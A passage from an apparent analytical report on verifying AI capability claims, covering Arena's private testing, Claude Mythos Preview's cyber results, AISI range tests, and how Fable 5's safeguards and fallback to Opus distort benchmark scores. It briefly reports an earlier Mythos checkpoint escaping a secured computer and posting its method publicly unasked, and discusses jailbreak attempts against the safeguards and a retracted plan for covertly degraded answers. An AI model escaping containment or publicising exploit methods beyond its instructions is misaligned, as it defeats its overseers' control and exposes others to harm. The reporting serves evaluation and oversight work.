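The sharpest disagreement was over a simulation of a family of variants with an average rating of 1,200. Singh and colleagues write in one passage that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, and in another that testing ten raised it by about 100. Arena replied that the original plot simply drew scores from a bell curve whose standard deviation the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The gain depends heavily on that choice. By the formula above, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 from ten requires about 65.

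Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, describes a test with identical submissions, so Arena's estimate appears to cover only luck. The estimate is plausible for that purpose, since the standard error with 3,000 votes per variant is about 6 points and the formula gives an inflation of about 14. The researchers instead allowed the variants to differ in quality, which raises the best score.

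Arena doesn't regard the real part of the gain as a distortion, because it argued that private testing helps companies identify their best models, which also benefits users. This is a good defence when the company releases the winning model, but it fails for Meta, which gave users a different one.

Luck alone is also unlikely to explain Maverick's fall. In the two Aya comparisons, the models ranked between the variants were about four points apart. At that spacing, 20 points of luck would move a model roughly five places, not the thirty that Maverick fell. Spacing varies across a leaderboard, but Meta's deliberate tuning for chat is a much better explanation. The private tests may still have contributed by showing Meta which style voters preferred.

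Private tests also give a company users' prompts, which it can train on. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one variant to testing three, the share of Arena prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model with different amounts of Arena data and compared them with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. The win rate rose from 23.5% for the copy trained without Arena data to 49.9% for the copy whose training mix was 70% Arena data. But the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

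Arena answered that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and fixed questions, so the result doesn't show how human voters would respond. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but the flat MMLU score still suggests that a model can get better at the kinds of requests Arena receives without becoming more capable overall.

### Arena's rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues called private testing of multiple variants an undisclosed policy. Arena replied that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, and the following month Willison (2024) quoted a passage from them that allowed anonymous testing, so private testing was not secret. But Arena promised in its reply to state explicitly that every provider could test several variants, which suggests that its earlier wording had not made this clear.

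Private testing continues under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy dated 30 April, and under a later version titled *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. A provider can submit several variants under anonymous labels, receive the results privately, and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. Arena sets no fixed limit on the number of variants and doesn't require the provider to publish how many it tried. Singh and colleagues had recommended a strict limit, for instance three variants at a time, and permanent publication of every score.

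The public leaderboard has stricter rules. Arena lists only models that people can download, reach through a public API or use in a public service. It makes an exception for a model that hasn't fully launched if the provider offers it to Arena's visitors for direct chat, publicly commits to a general release within two weeks, and confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

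These rules would have kept the experimental Maverick off the public leaderboard unless Meta had released that same version. Outsiders can help check the provider's written promise when a model is downloadable, but Arena relies much more on the provider's word when the model is available only through an API.

Arena also marks a score as preliminary if it includes votes from before the model's release, and removes the mark once it has "enough fresh votes". In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to require 2,000 new votes, but only where a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule covers every privately tested model but doesn't specify a number. Arena also doesn't say whether it then drops the old votes. In the example above, the last 7.5 points of luck would disappear only if it did.

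The April policy let providers choose a system prompt when Arena tested a public model, so even the released checkpoint's score could be based on answers that customers would not ordinarily get. The later version of the policy does not include this permission.

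## Claude Mythos Preview and the 2026 proofs: claims about models the public cannot run

Outsiders found the gaps behind o3's and Llama 4 Maverick's scores by testing the public versions. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, there was no public version to test. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

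Anthropic restricted the model because it was so good at hacking. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn security flaws into exploits and combine those exploits into complete attacks.

### What rested on Anthropic's word

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, admit that some of their claims are "difficult to verify". Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers.

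Anthropic published SHA-3 hashes of some reports and exploits instead of the files themselves. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and nobody can feasibly write a different file that matches it, so the hashes committed Anthropic to particular files. The company promised to release each file within 135 days of telling the affected developer. Until it released the files, nobody outside could tell whether an exploit worked. Even a released file doesn't show how much a person helped to write it.

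Anthropic's tests with a known number of attempts were more informative. In one, models tried to exploit flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The system card describes a test of 250 trials, which would make Mythos Preview's success rate 72%. But the test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, and nearly every success relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. In all, it could exploit four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one.

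In another test, Anthropic ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets. Opus 4.6's best result was a single crash at the third of five severity levels. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview scored higher on ordinary benchmarks, such as 93.9% against Opus 4.6's 80.8% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified. Nobody without access to Mythos Preview could repeat any of these tests.

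Some claims could not have been checked even if the public had been able to run the model. Anthropic's internal index of capabilities had been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the comparison started. The company attributed the acceleration to human research rather than AI assistance. Its most direct evidence was interviews with the researchers involved, which it described as the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly". An outsider would need Anthropic's research records to check the company's explanation. Anthropic says it gave external reviewers additional detail.

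### AISI tested two checkpoints

The most detailed independent tests came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested it on two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to attack in many linked steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network, and AISI estimates that its 32 steps would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, and finished all 32 in three of ten attempts. It never finished the other range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site.

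A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Anthropic had since provided a newer checkpoint, which did better on both ranges.

| Cyber range | First Mythos Preview checkpoint | Newer checkpoint | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, the newer one would still lead by at least this much about 18% of the time on The Last Ones and 11% on Cooling Tower. A combined lead this large would occur only about 3% of the time, so the newer checkpoint was probably better. AISI concluded that its estimates of frontier AI capabilities can change with later versions of the same model, even without a new release.

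Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies the stronger checkpoint as the one that Glasswing participants received on 7 April. Sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but some of the results they relied on came from the weaker checkpoint, and other tests were too easy to separate the two models. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, the stronger checkpoint was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

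Anthropic's system card also mixes versions. Most of its results come from the final snapshot, but the outside cybersecurity testers had "an early snapshot". Anthropic doesn't name the testers, though their results resemble AISI's, including the failure on an industrial range. Anthropic correctly called these results a lower bound, but it also wrote that this failure "bounded" the size of the model's improvement. If Epoch AI is right, partners received a checkpoint that same day that could complete Cooling Tower, so testing an earlier checkpoint made the model look less dangerous than it was.

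Earlier checkpoints could also make the model's behaviour look worse. In one test, a simulated user told an earlier version of Mythos Preview to escape from a secured computer. It did so, and posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* listed this among the things Mythos did, but didn't mention that it was an earlier version. According to Anthropic, all of the most severe incidents involved earlier versions, and later training greatly reduced such behaviour without eliminating it.

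### Real vulnerabilities, disputed severity

Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that by 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Both companies can check their own code, so their findings are good evidence that the flaws exist.

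The counts are weaker evidence that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage, and the same amount of searching with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. Curl, a program for transferring data, was a harder test because it had been heavily audited and its maintainers had already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, but only one was real, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview a clear advance in writing exploits, but thought its advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

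The model's severity ratings look less reliable in a larger sample. In April, Anthropic reported that its contractors had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. By May, reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 findings in open-source software that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real vulnerabilities but only 62.4% as high or critical.

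The developers who maintain the affected software were even harsher. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after launch. Of the findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, so the maintainers agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings.

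Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that about 91% of findings are real, because the ledger has more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). But those 247 are only 9% of the ledger's 2,736 entries, about what we would expect if the claim were true. The share could still rise, since maintainers hadn't yet confirmed a fix for most of the rest. A more serious problem is that Anthropic's dashboard shows 421 patched findings while its ledger shows only 202, and an outsider cannot tell which is right.

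### What a machine-checked proof settles

Outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that helped find it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reported that Alpöge had released millions of lines of code but no formal paper, and that the proof was more than 250,000 pages long.

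The code is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the code assumes nothing extra, but this is far less work than reading the proof. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the community around Lean and its mathematical library has verified the result.

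The proof does not show how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge says he combined two ideas from a simpler "toy setting" and guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His timeline starts on 6 October with a related result from OpenAI and reaches the generalized Riemann hypothesis on 16 November. This is strong evidence of what an expert mathematician and Claude could do together in about six weeks, building on other people's recent results, but it doesn't show that Claude would have found the proof if a customer had simply asked for one.

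A similar request had failed a few months earlier. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) described how a staff member had asked Claude to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. An unreleased research version did not prove it but improved a longstanding result on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stressed that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. The later success could have come from a better checkpoint, Alpöge's guidance, new ideas from other researchers, or simply more attempts. In his announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Alpöge credits only "Claude", without specifying a version.

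OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, led to a dispute over where the ideas came from. Scientific American reported that OpenAI credited an internal model. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company started on the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denied the allegations. Checking the proof cannot settle where the ideas came from, but their origin affects what readers can conclude about the model, since choosing a promising method may be a large part of the work.

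Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, observed that mathematicians had begun using Lean proofs as time-stamps, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form that people can follow. A Lean proof is much better evidence than one of Anthropic's hashes because others can check its contents immediately, but it is hardly any better as a record of how the model worked.

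In the first weeks of internal use at Anthropic, several claims circulated that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, the contributions appeared to be real but smaller or of a different kind than people had thought. In some cases, an apparent discovery was "reliable execution of a human-specified approach".

### From one success to a measured capability

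A single proof also says little about how often a model succeeds. Suppose a company tries its model on 100 open problems and has an independent 1% chance of solving each. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If the company announces only the success, the public cannot distinguish this model from one that solved the only problem it tried.

Costs are just as easy to misread. Carlini and colleagues found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD in a run that cost under $50. That run was one of about a thousand, which together cost just under $20,000, and they warned that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight. The runs also produced several dozen other findings, so the total overstates the cost of finding that one flaw. Anthropic published both figures, so readers can take both into account.

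A discovery made with a public model is easier to follow up. In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebraic geometry. Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5 but stricter safeguards. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* noted that Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only a few weeks before the discovery. Other people could give the same model the same problem many times and count its successes. They would have to block web searches because the answer is now public. Anthropic would also have to keep the original snapshot available.

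Each broader claim about a proof needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Disclosure that would support it |
|---|---|
| The theorem is true | The machine-checked proof and its formal statement |
| The model often solves such problems | A list of problems chosen beforehand, with every attempt and failure |
| It does so cheaply | The total computing cost, including failed runs, and the hours people spent |
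| It needs little human help | Full prompts and transcripts, and a rerun by people who don't know the solution |
| Customers could get the same result | A rerun on a named released version, with safeguards on and at an effort setting on sale |

For an unreleased model, the developer could let outside mathematicians do the reruns under a confidentiality agreement.

### Should developers publish claims about models they withhold?

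Anthropic publicised Mythos Preview mainly to give defenders time before attackers had a similar model. Its worry that similar models would soon follow proved sensible. On the day of the announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was finalising one for restricted release. By May, AISI had found that GPT-5.5 could finish The Last Ones as often as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint had. Mozilla's 271 fixes show that a well-staffed developer could make good use of even a short head start.

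Open-source projects benefited much less. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, noted that maintainers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 findings that Anthropic had disclosed to them by 22 May. Some maintainers told Anthropic they lacked the capacity to keep up and asked it to slow down.

A model can pose risks before it is released, so outsiders also need to know how the company uses it internally. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes extensive use of Mythos Preview within the company, including for research and model training, often with little human involvement. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version but promised to show them to some external reviewers and ask whether the removals were justified. Such a review can't replace public evidence, but it is better than having only Anthropic judge the removals.

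The argument against publishing claims about models the public cannot run is that a company can win attention for a product while withholding the means to check its claims. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it planned to charge Project Glasswing participants for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and objects that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'". He also rejects the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

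Schneier's criticism is strongest on the vulnerability counts, which depend on both the model's ability and the money spent on searching. It is weaker on exploits and multi-step attacks, where AISI and independent benchmarks support Anthropic. A developer can give an early warning without releasing its model, but the warning is more credible if outsiders have tested the checkpoint that partners receive. If AISI had finished testing that checkpoint before 7 April, readers could have learned on launch day that the model could complete Cooling Tower.

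## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one set of weights with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Mythos Preview from the public, Anthropic released a somewhat stronger model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while only vetted partners could use Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards. Outsiders could now test a model of this class, but only on requests that Fable's safeguards let through. On one well-known science test, the safeguards stopped more than a third of the questions.

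### What happens to a flagged request

In its launch post, Anthropic named three areas that Fable's classifiers cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

If no classifier flags a request, Fable should perform as well as Mythos 5. In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, a flagged request goes automatically to Claude Opus 4.8. Through the API, it fails by default and the programmer receives a reason for the refusal. The programmer can then send the request to Opus or set Anthropic's servers to do so automatically. The same biology question could therefore get a good answer in the apps but, by default, no answer through the API.

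Some other Claude products don't let the user turn off fallback. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the coding tool Claude Code records each switch to Opus in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. A tester who reads only the answers won't notice that Opus wrote some of them.

Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback. It had made the classifiers deliberately cautious so that it could launch sooner, accepting that they would catch harmless requests. Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus.

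The safeguards removed also depend on who receives the model. Anthropic's cybersecurity partners received it without the cybersecurity safeguards. The company also planned a programme that would give biologists the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. The launch post calls this second version "Fable 5" with some safeguards removed in one passage and "Mythos 5" in another. A score labelled "Mythos 5" is therefore ambiguous unless the developer specifies which safeguards were off.

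### One benchmark table for two products

Anthropic's launch table put both products in one column. A business guide from Brandrums explains that the column showed the higher of the two scores, and that a star marked rows where the figure belonged to Mythos 5. (Brandrums' own copy doesn't follow this rule throughout, since it gives Fable's 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified although Mythos scored 95.5%.)

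Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed almost equally well on most coding tasks. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80.0%, according to figures that a reader copied from Anthropic's system card. The software company Vellum mistakenly credited the 80.3% to Fable 5, which overstated its score by only 0.3 percentage points.

The difference was larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. Mythos scored 88.0%, Fable 84.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 83.4%. Anthropic led by 4.6 points with the starred Mythos score, but by only 0.9 points with Fable, the model most customers could buy.

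Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the system card reports that Opus took over partway through 20.9% of Fable's attempts on this test. If Fable and Mythos did equally well on the other attempts, the whole 3.7-point gap came from the attempts Opus finished. The success rate on those would have to be about 18 points lower with Opus finishing the work than with Mythos doing all of it.

Even Anthropic mixed up the names. Two days after launch, it changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three parts of the system card.

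The November table for version 5.2 has better labels. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page states that results are for Fable 5.2, with safeguards on and at the highest available effort, unless marked otherwise. For Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, the page gives both scores, 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

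Three rows still contain only Mythos scores, two on cybersecurity and one on protein design. A Fable customer can see that the weights scored 89.6% at rediscovering known software flaws, but not what Fable itself would score. Comparisons with other models in these rows also need care, because Opus 5.5 was tested without safeguards and OpenAI's only entry, listed in the GPT-6 Astra column, is for GPT-6 Cyber. On CyScenarioBench, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but according to a footnote the two companies used different tasks, so these scores can't show which model is better.

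### Three ways to score a refusal

Outside testers had to decide what to do when Fable refused a question. Suppose the classifiers divert a share d of the questions. Fable answers the rest with accuracy f, and Opus answers the diverted ones with accuracy o. A tester can then report three different scores:

blended score = (1 − d) × f + d × o

refusal-as-failure score = (1 − d) × f

pure score = f

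The blended score measures what a customer with fallback gets. Counting refusals as failures gives the result for an API customer who hasn't turned fallback on. The pure score comes closest to measuring the shared weights, but it covers only the questions the classifiers let through. Those questions may be easier or harder than the rest, so a fair comparison needs the rival models' scores on the same subset.

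Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable before launch at Anthropic's request and published scores that blend Fable's answers with Opus's. Opus answered in about 8% of the tasks in the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, and most of these were science questions. Fable came first with 64.9, about five points ahead of GPT-5.5.

Blending probably understated Fable's lead over Opus slightly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, Fable scored 53%, seven points more than Opus 4.8, and fell back to Opus on 9% of the questions. Opus should do about equally well on that 9% whether a tester asks it directly or reaches it through Fable, so the lead must come from the other 91%, where it would be nearly eight points.

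The testing company Vals AI also turned on fallback, after finding that the API often refused questions about biology and cybersecurity. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists the tests that this affected most. They include MMLU Pro, a test of general knowledge, so the classifiers were also catching more general requests. DeepLearning.AI reports a second set of Vals AI scores, with refusals counted as failures. On the Vals Index, which combines several economically useful tasks, the score fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

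On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Fable's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. If both scores come from the same runs, the difference between them is d × o, the share of questions that Opus answered correctly in Fable's place. That share is 37.6%, or about 75 questions.

The classifiers must have diverted at least that many, because Opus may also have got some wrong. They diverted at most 44.4%, because only 6.8% of all the answers were wrong. Fable's accuracy on the questions it did answer was therefore between 89% and 100%. The 55.56% figure shows that an API customer without fallback would often get no answer, and is no evidence that Fable is bad at science.

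The blended 93.18% is close to the 94.1% that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5, but Opus 4.8 is also very good at these exam questions, so a stronger model has little room to do better. Losing access to Fable could matter much more to a scientist on harder research tasks.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives both scores for the September version, this time with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. It also gives the number of tasks that involved fallback, and readers can use these figures to calculate the pure scores in the last column.

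| Test | Model | Blended | Refusals as failures | Pure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Fable 5 | 93.2% | 55.6% | 89–100% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

On SRE Bench, 195 of 262 tasks involved fallback to Opus models. Fable passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (41.8%), while 32 of the other 195 succeeded. The overall score of 22.9% therefore mostly measures the Opus models. Fable's weights might not solve 41.8% of the whole test, though, because the 195 flagged tasks may be harder. Running those tasks on Mythos 5.1 could show whether they are.

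Testers can also exclude the refused tasks and score only the rest. Tessl, which makes tools for coding agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks that both completed, and Fable led narrowly, 92.9 to 92.0. Tessl disclosed that it had excluded 26 tasks that Fable refused and Opus finished. Counting those as zero for Fable would have lowered its score to about 90.3 and probably put Opus ahead.

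The refusal rate also depends on the harness. LatchBio, a biology software company, found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the tasks in one biology benchmark when run in a harness called Pi, but 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5 had refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark not about biosecurity. A tester therefore can't measure the refusal rate in one harness and apply it to another.

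### The Agents' Last Exam figures

Fable 5 passed 22.0% of 152 public tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks built with more than 250 industry experts. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. Fable ran in Claude Code, where fallback to Opus happens automatically. The main results table lists the 22.0% under Fable without showing how much of the work Opus did.

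DeepLearning.AI reports a breakdown from the benchmark's team. The safeguards diverted about 35% of the tasks, often because the classifiers mistook a science question for a cybersecurity or biology risk. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, and the pass rate on the diverted tasks was 17.6%. These figures give an average of 21.0%, not 22.0%. An average of 22.0% would require only about 15% of tasks to have been diverted.

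The number of tasks in the benchmark suggests an explanation. If Fable did 101 tasks alone and the remaining 51 with Opus's help, the diverted share would be 34%, close to the reported 35%. Passing 23 of the 101 would give a rate of 22.8%, and passing 9 of the 51 would give 17.6%. DeepLearning.AI also gives GPT-5.5 a rate of 23.8% in the comparison with Fable's undiverted tasks, which fits 24 passes out of 101.

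That makes 32 passes, or 21.1%. The published 22.0% corresponds to 33.5 passes. The half probably comes from averaging repeated runs, which Sun and colleagues did for some models. If so, the breakdown would describe one run of each task, while the composite would be an average over more runs. This explanation is inferred from rounded percentages, but it fits all of them, and the two totals differ by only one and a half tasks.

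It also changes how Fable compares with its predecessor. If every diverted task counts as a failure, Fable passes 23 of 152 tasks (15.1%), slightly below Opus 4.8 working by itself, whereas its pure score of 22.8% is well above Opus 4.8's.

A diverted share of about a third can be consistent with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions, because benchmarks often test difficult science, while ordinary customers spend much of their time on things like emails and websites. Long tasks are also more likely to trigger the classifiers at some point. If each request had an independent 1% chance of triggering one, a task with 40 requests would involve fallback about a third of the time.

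### Why ARC Prize would not send its questions

Anthropic also began keeping all prompts to Mythos-class models and their answers for 30 days, even when customers used the models through another company's platform. It wanted the records to spot new ways around the safeguards, especially attacks spread over many requests, and to find harmless requests that the classifiers had flagged. It promised to log every time a person looked at the data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it.

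ARC Prize at first declined to test Fable 5 because of this rule. The nonprofit acknowledges that some puzzles may leak even when a provider agrees to keep no data, and later scores on a leaked puzzle become suspect for every company's models. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators also withheld their private prompts, according to DeepLearning.AI.

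ARC Prize's caution was reasonable even if Anthropic kept every promise, because a tester can't check whether a company has deleted a file, and an exception for one developer would be unfair to the others. But it meant that Fable 5 launched without a score on one of the few reasoning tests whose questions its developer couldn't have seen.

When ARC Prize scored Fable 5.2 in November, the 30-day rule was still Anthropic's default for Mythos models, but the company was preparing a system that runs safety monitoring automatically on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. That would suit benchmark designers, because they could keep their questions on their own systems while Anthropic could still look for attacks.

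### Limits that users could not see

The fallback system tells users when Opus has replaced Fable, but Anthropic originally planned no such notice for requests for help with developing frontier language models. According to the first version of the system card, Fable would give less effective help with these requests instead of refusing them or passing them to Opus. In the passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

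Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable could speed up other developers whose models pose similar risks but lack comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the ban would not stop the companies most willing to break it.

Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026, Fortune) reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that it would increase the imbalance of power, because Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

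Testers could no longer tell whether a weak answer was due to a lack of ability. If Fable had done badly on a test of designing training systems, the weights might have lacked the skill, or the hidden limits might have held them back. To score the weights alone, a tester would have to leave out the answers the limits had affected, and nobody outside Anthropic would have known which those were.

Such tests are important for judging how quickly AI could speed up its own development. In September, Vals AI scored Fable 5.1 at 35.03% on five tasks in autonomous language model research, ahead of Opus 5 at 32.10%. If hidden limits had been in place, readers would have had to treat the 35.03% as a lower bound, without knowing how close it was to the model's full capability. A drop from one version to the next could have meant either stricter limits or a less capable model.

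Anthropic backed down within two days and apologised. A spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus, or return a reason for the refusal through the API. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June to reflect the change.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe visible safeguards. An attacker who sees a notice knows that the request triggered the safeguard, and can reword it and try again. A visible classifier therefore has to cover a wider range of requests to be equally hard to evade, and will catch more innocent ones. A hidden classifier can be narrow, which also let Anthropic ship sooner.

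Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* but thinks it leaves out a larger problem. If the limits affect 0.03% of requests but people worry about them in 3%, far more users lose confidence in their answers than receive a bad one. Mowshowitz would prefer a visible switch to Opus, even in ten times as many cases. This is also better for testers, who can count visible refusals, however annoying, and correct for them.

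### Were the safeguards worth the loss?

Anthropic had good reason not to release the weights without safeguards, because Mythos 5 was slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, which the company had already considered too dangerous for general release. In Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests, with fallback turned off and nobody trying to evade the safeguards, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress. People who were paid to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a method of getting around the safeguards on almost any request, found none in over 1,000 hours. However, AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

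In the system card for both products, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons, but said this was much less clear than it had been for earlier models. Anthropic also believed that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The GPQA result nevertheless suggests that the biology and chemistry classifiers were far too broad. Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 75 of the questions that Fable was not allowed to answer. Since Opus was available to everyone, diverting those questions did not keep dangerous knowledge from anyone. Anthropic admitted that it had traded precision for an earlier launch. The practical alternative in June was probably no Fable at all, which, as Mowshowitz points out, would have meant Opus handling every request instead of 5% of them.

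Outside testers could measure the shared weights quite well through Fable in most coding and office work, where the classifiers rarely interfered. With Mythos Preview, they could measure nothing without Anthropic's permission. In cybersecurity and biology, however, Vals AI met refusals from Fable nearly 100% of the time, so outsiders would need Mythos 5 to test those abilities. DeepLearning.AI concludes that the safeguards made direct measurement of Fable's capabilities impossible, which is true for those two fields but not for most coding and office work.

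DeepLearning.AI's other complaint, that Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time, is harder to answer. A score measured with safeguards on can go out of date even if the weights stay the same. After a suspension of access in June, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with added safeguards. Mercor then reran its software engineering test, APEX-SWE, and Fable 5's score dropped from 65.5% to 54.8%.

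Almost all of the loss came from the half of the test that involves finding faults from the records that running software produces. The score there fell from 69.7% to 50.3%, while the score for connecting software systems fell only two points. On Mercor's separate test of office work, Fable solved 243 of 480 tasks, down from 246. Mercor blames the added safeguards, which fits the uneven pattern, since a generally weaker model should have done worse on everything. A customer who chose Fable in June to diagnose faults would have been badly misled by the launch score, even though the name was the same.

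Anthropic can reduce both problems by making the classifiers more precise. It partly did so in July with Opus 5, which answers biology and chemistry questions itself because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those areas, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Vals AI (2026) again published both kinds of score. Counting fallback as failure lowered Opus 5's score from 84.64% to 81.27% on Terminal-Bench and by 0.01 percentage points on MMLU Pro.

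## Studies of hosted models that later changed or were withdrawn

Mercor could measure the drop in Fable 5's score because it ran the same test before and after the safeguards changed. Many academic studies also depend on models that run only on a company's servers, and the company can change or withdraw a model soon after a paper about it is published.

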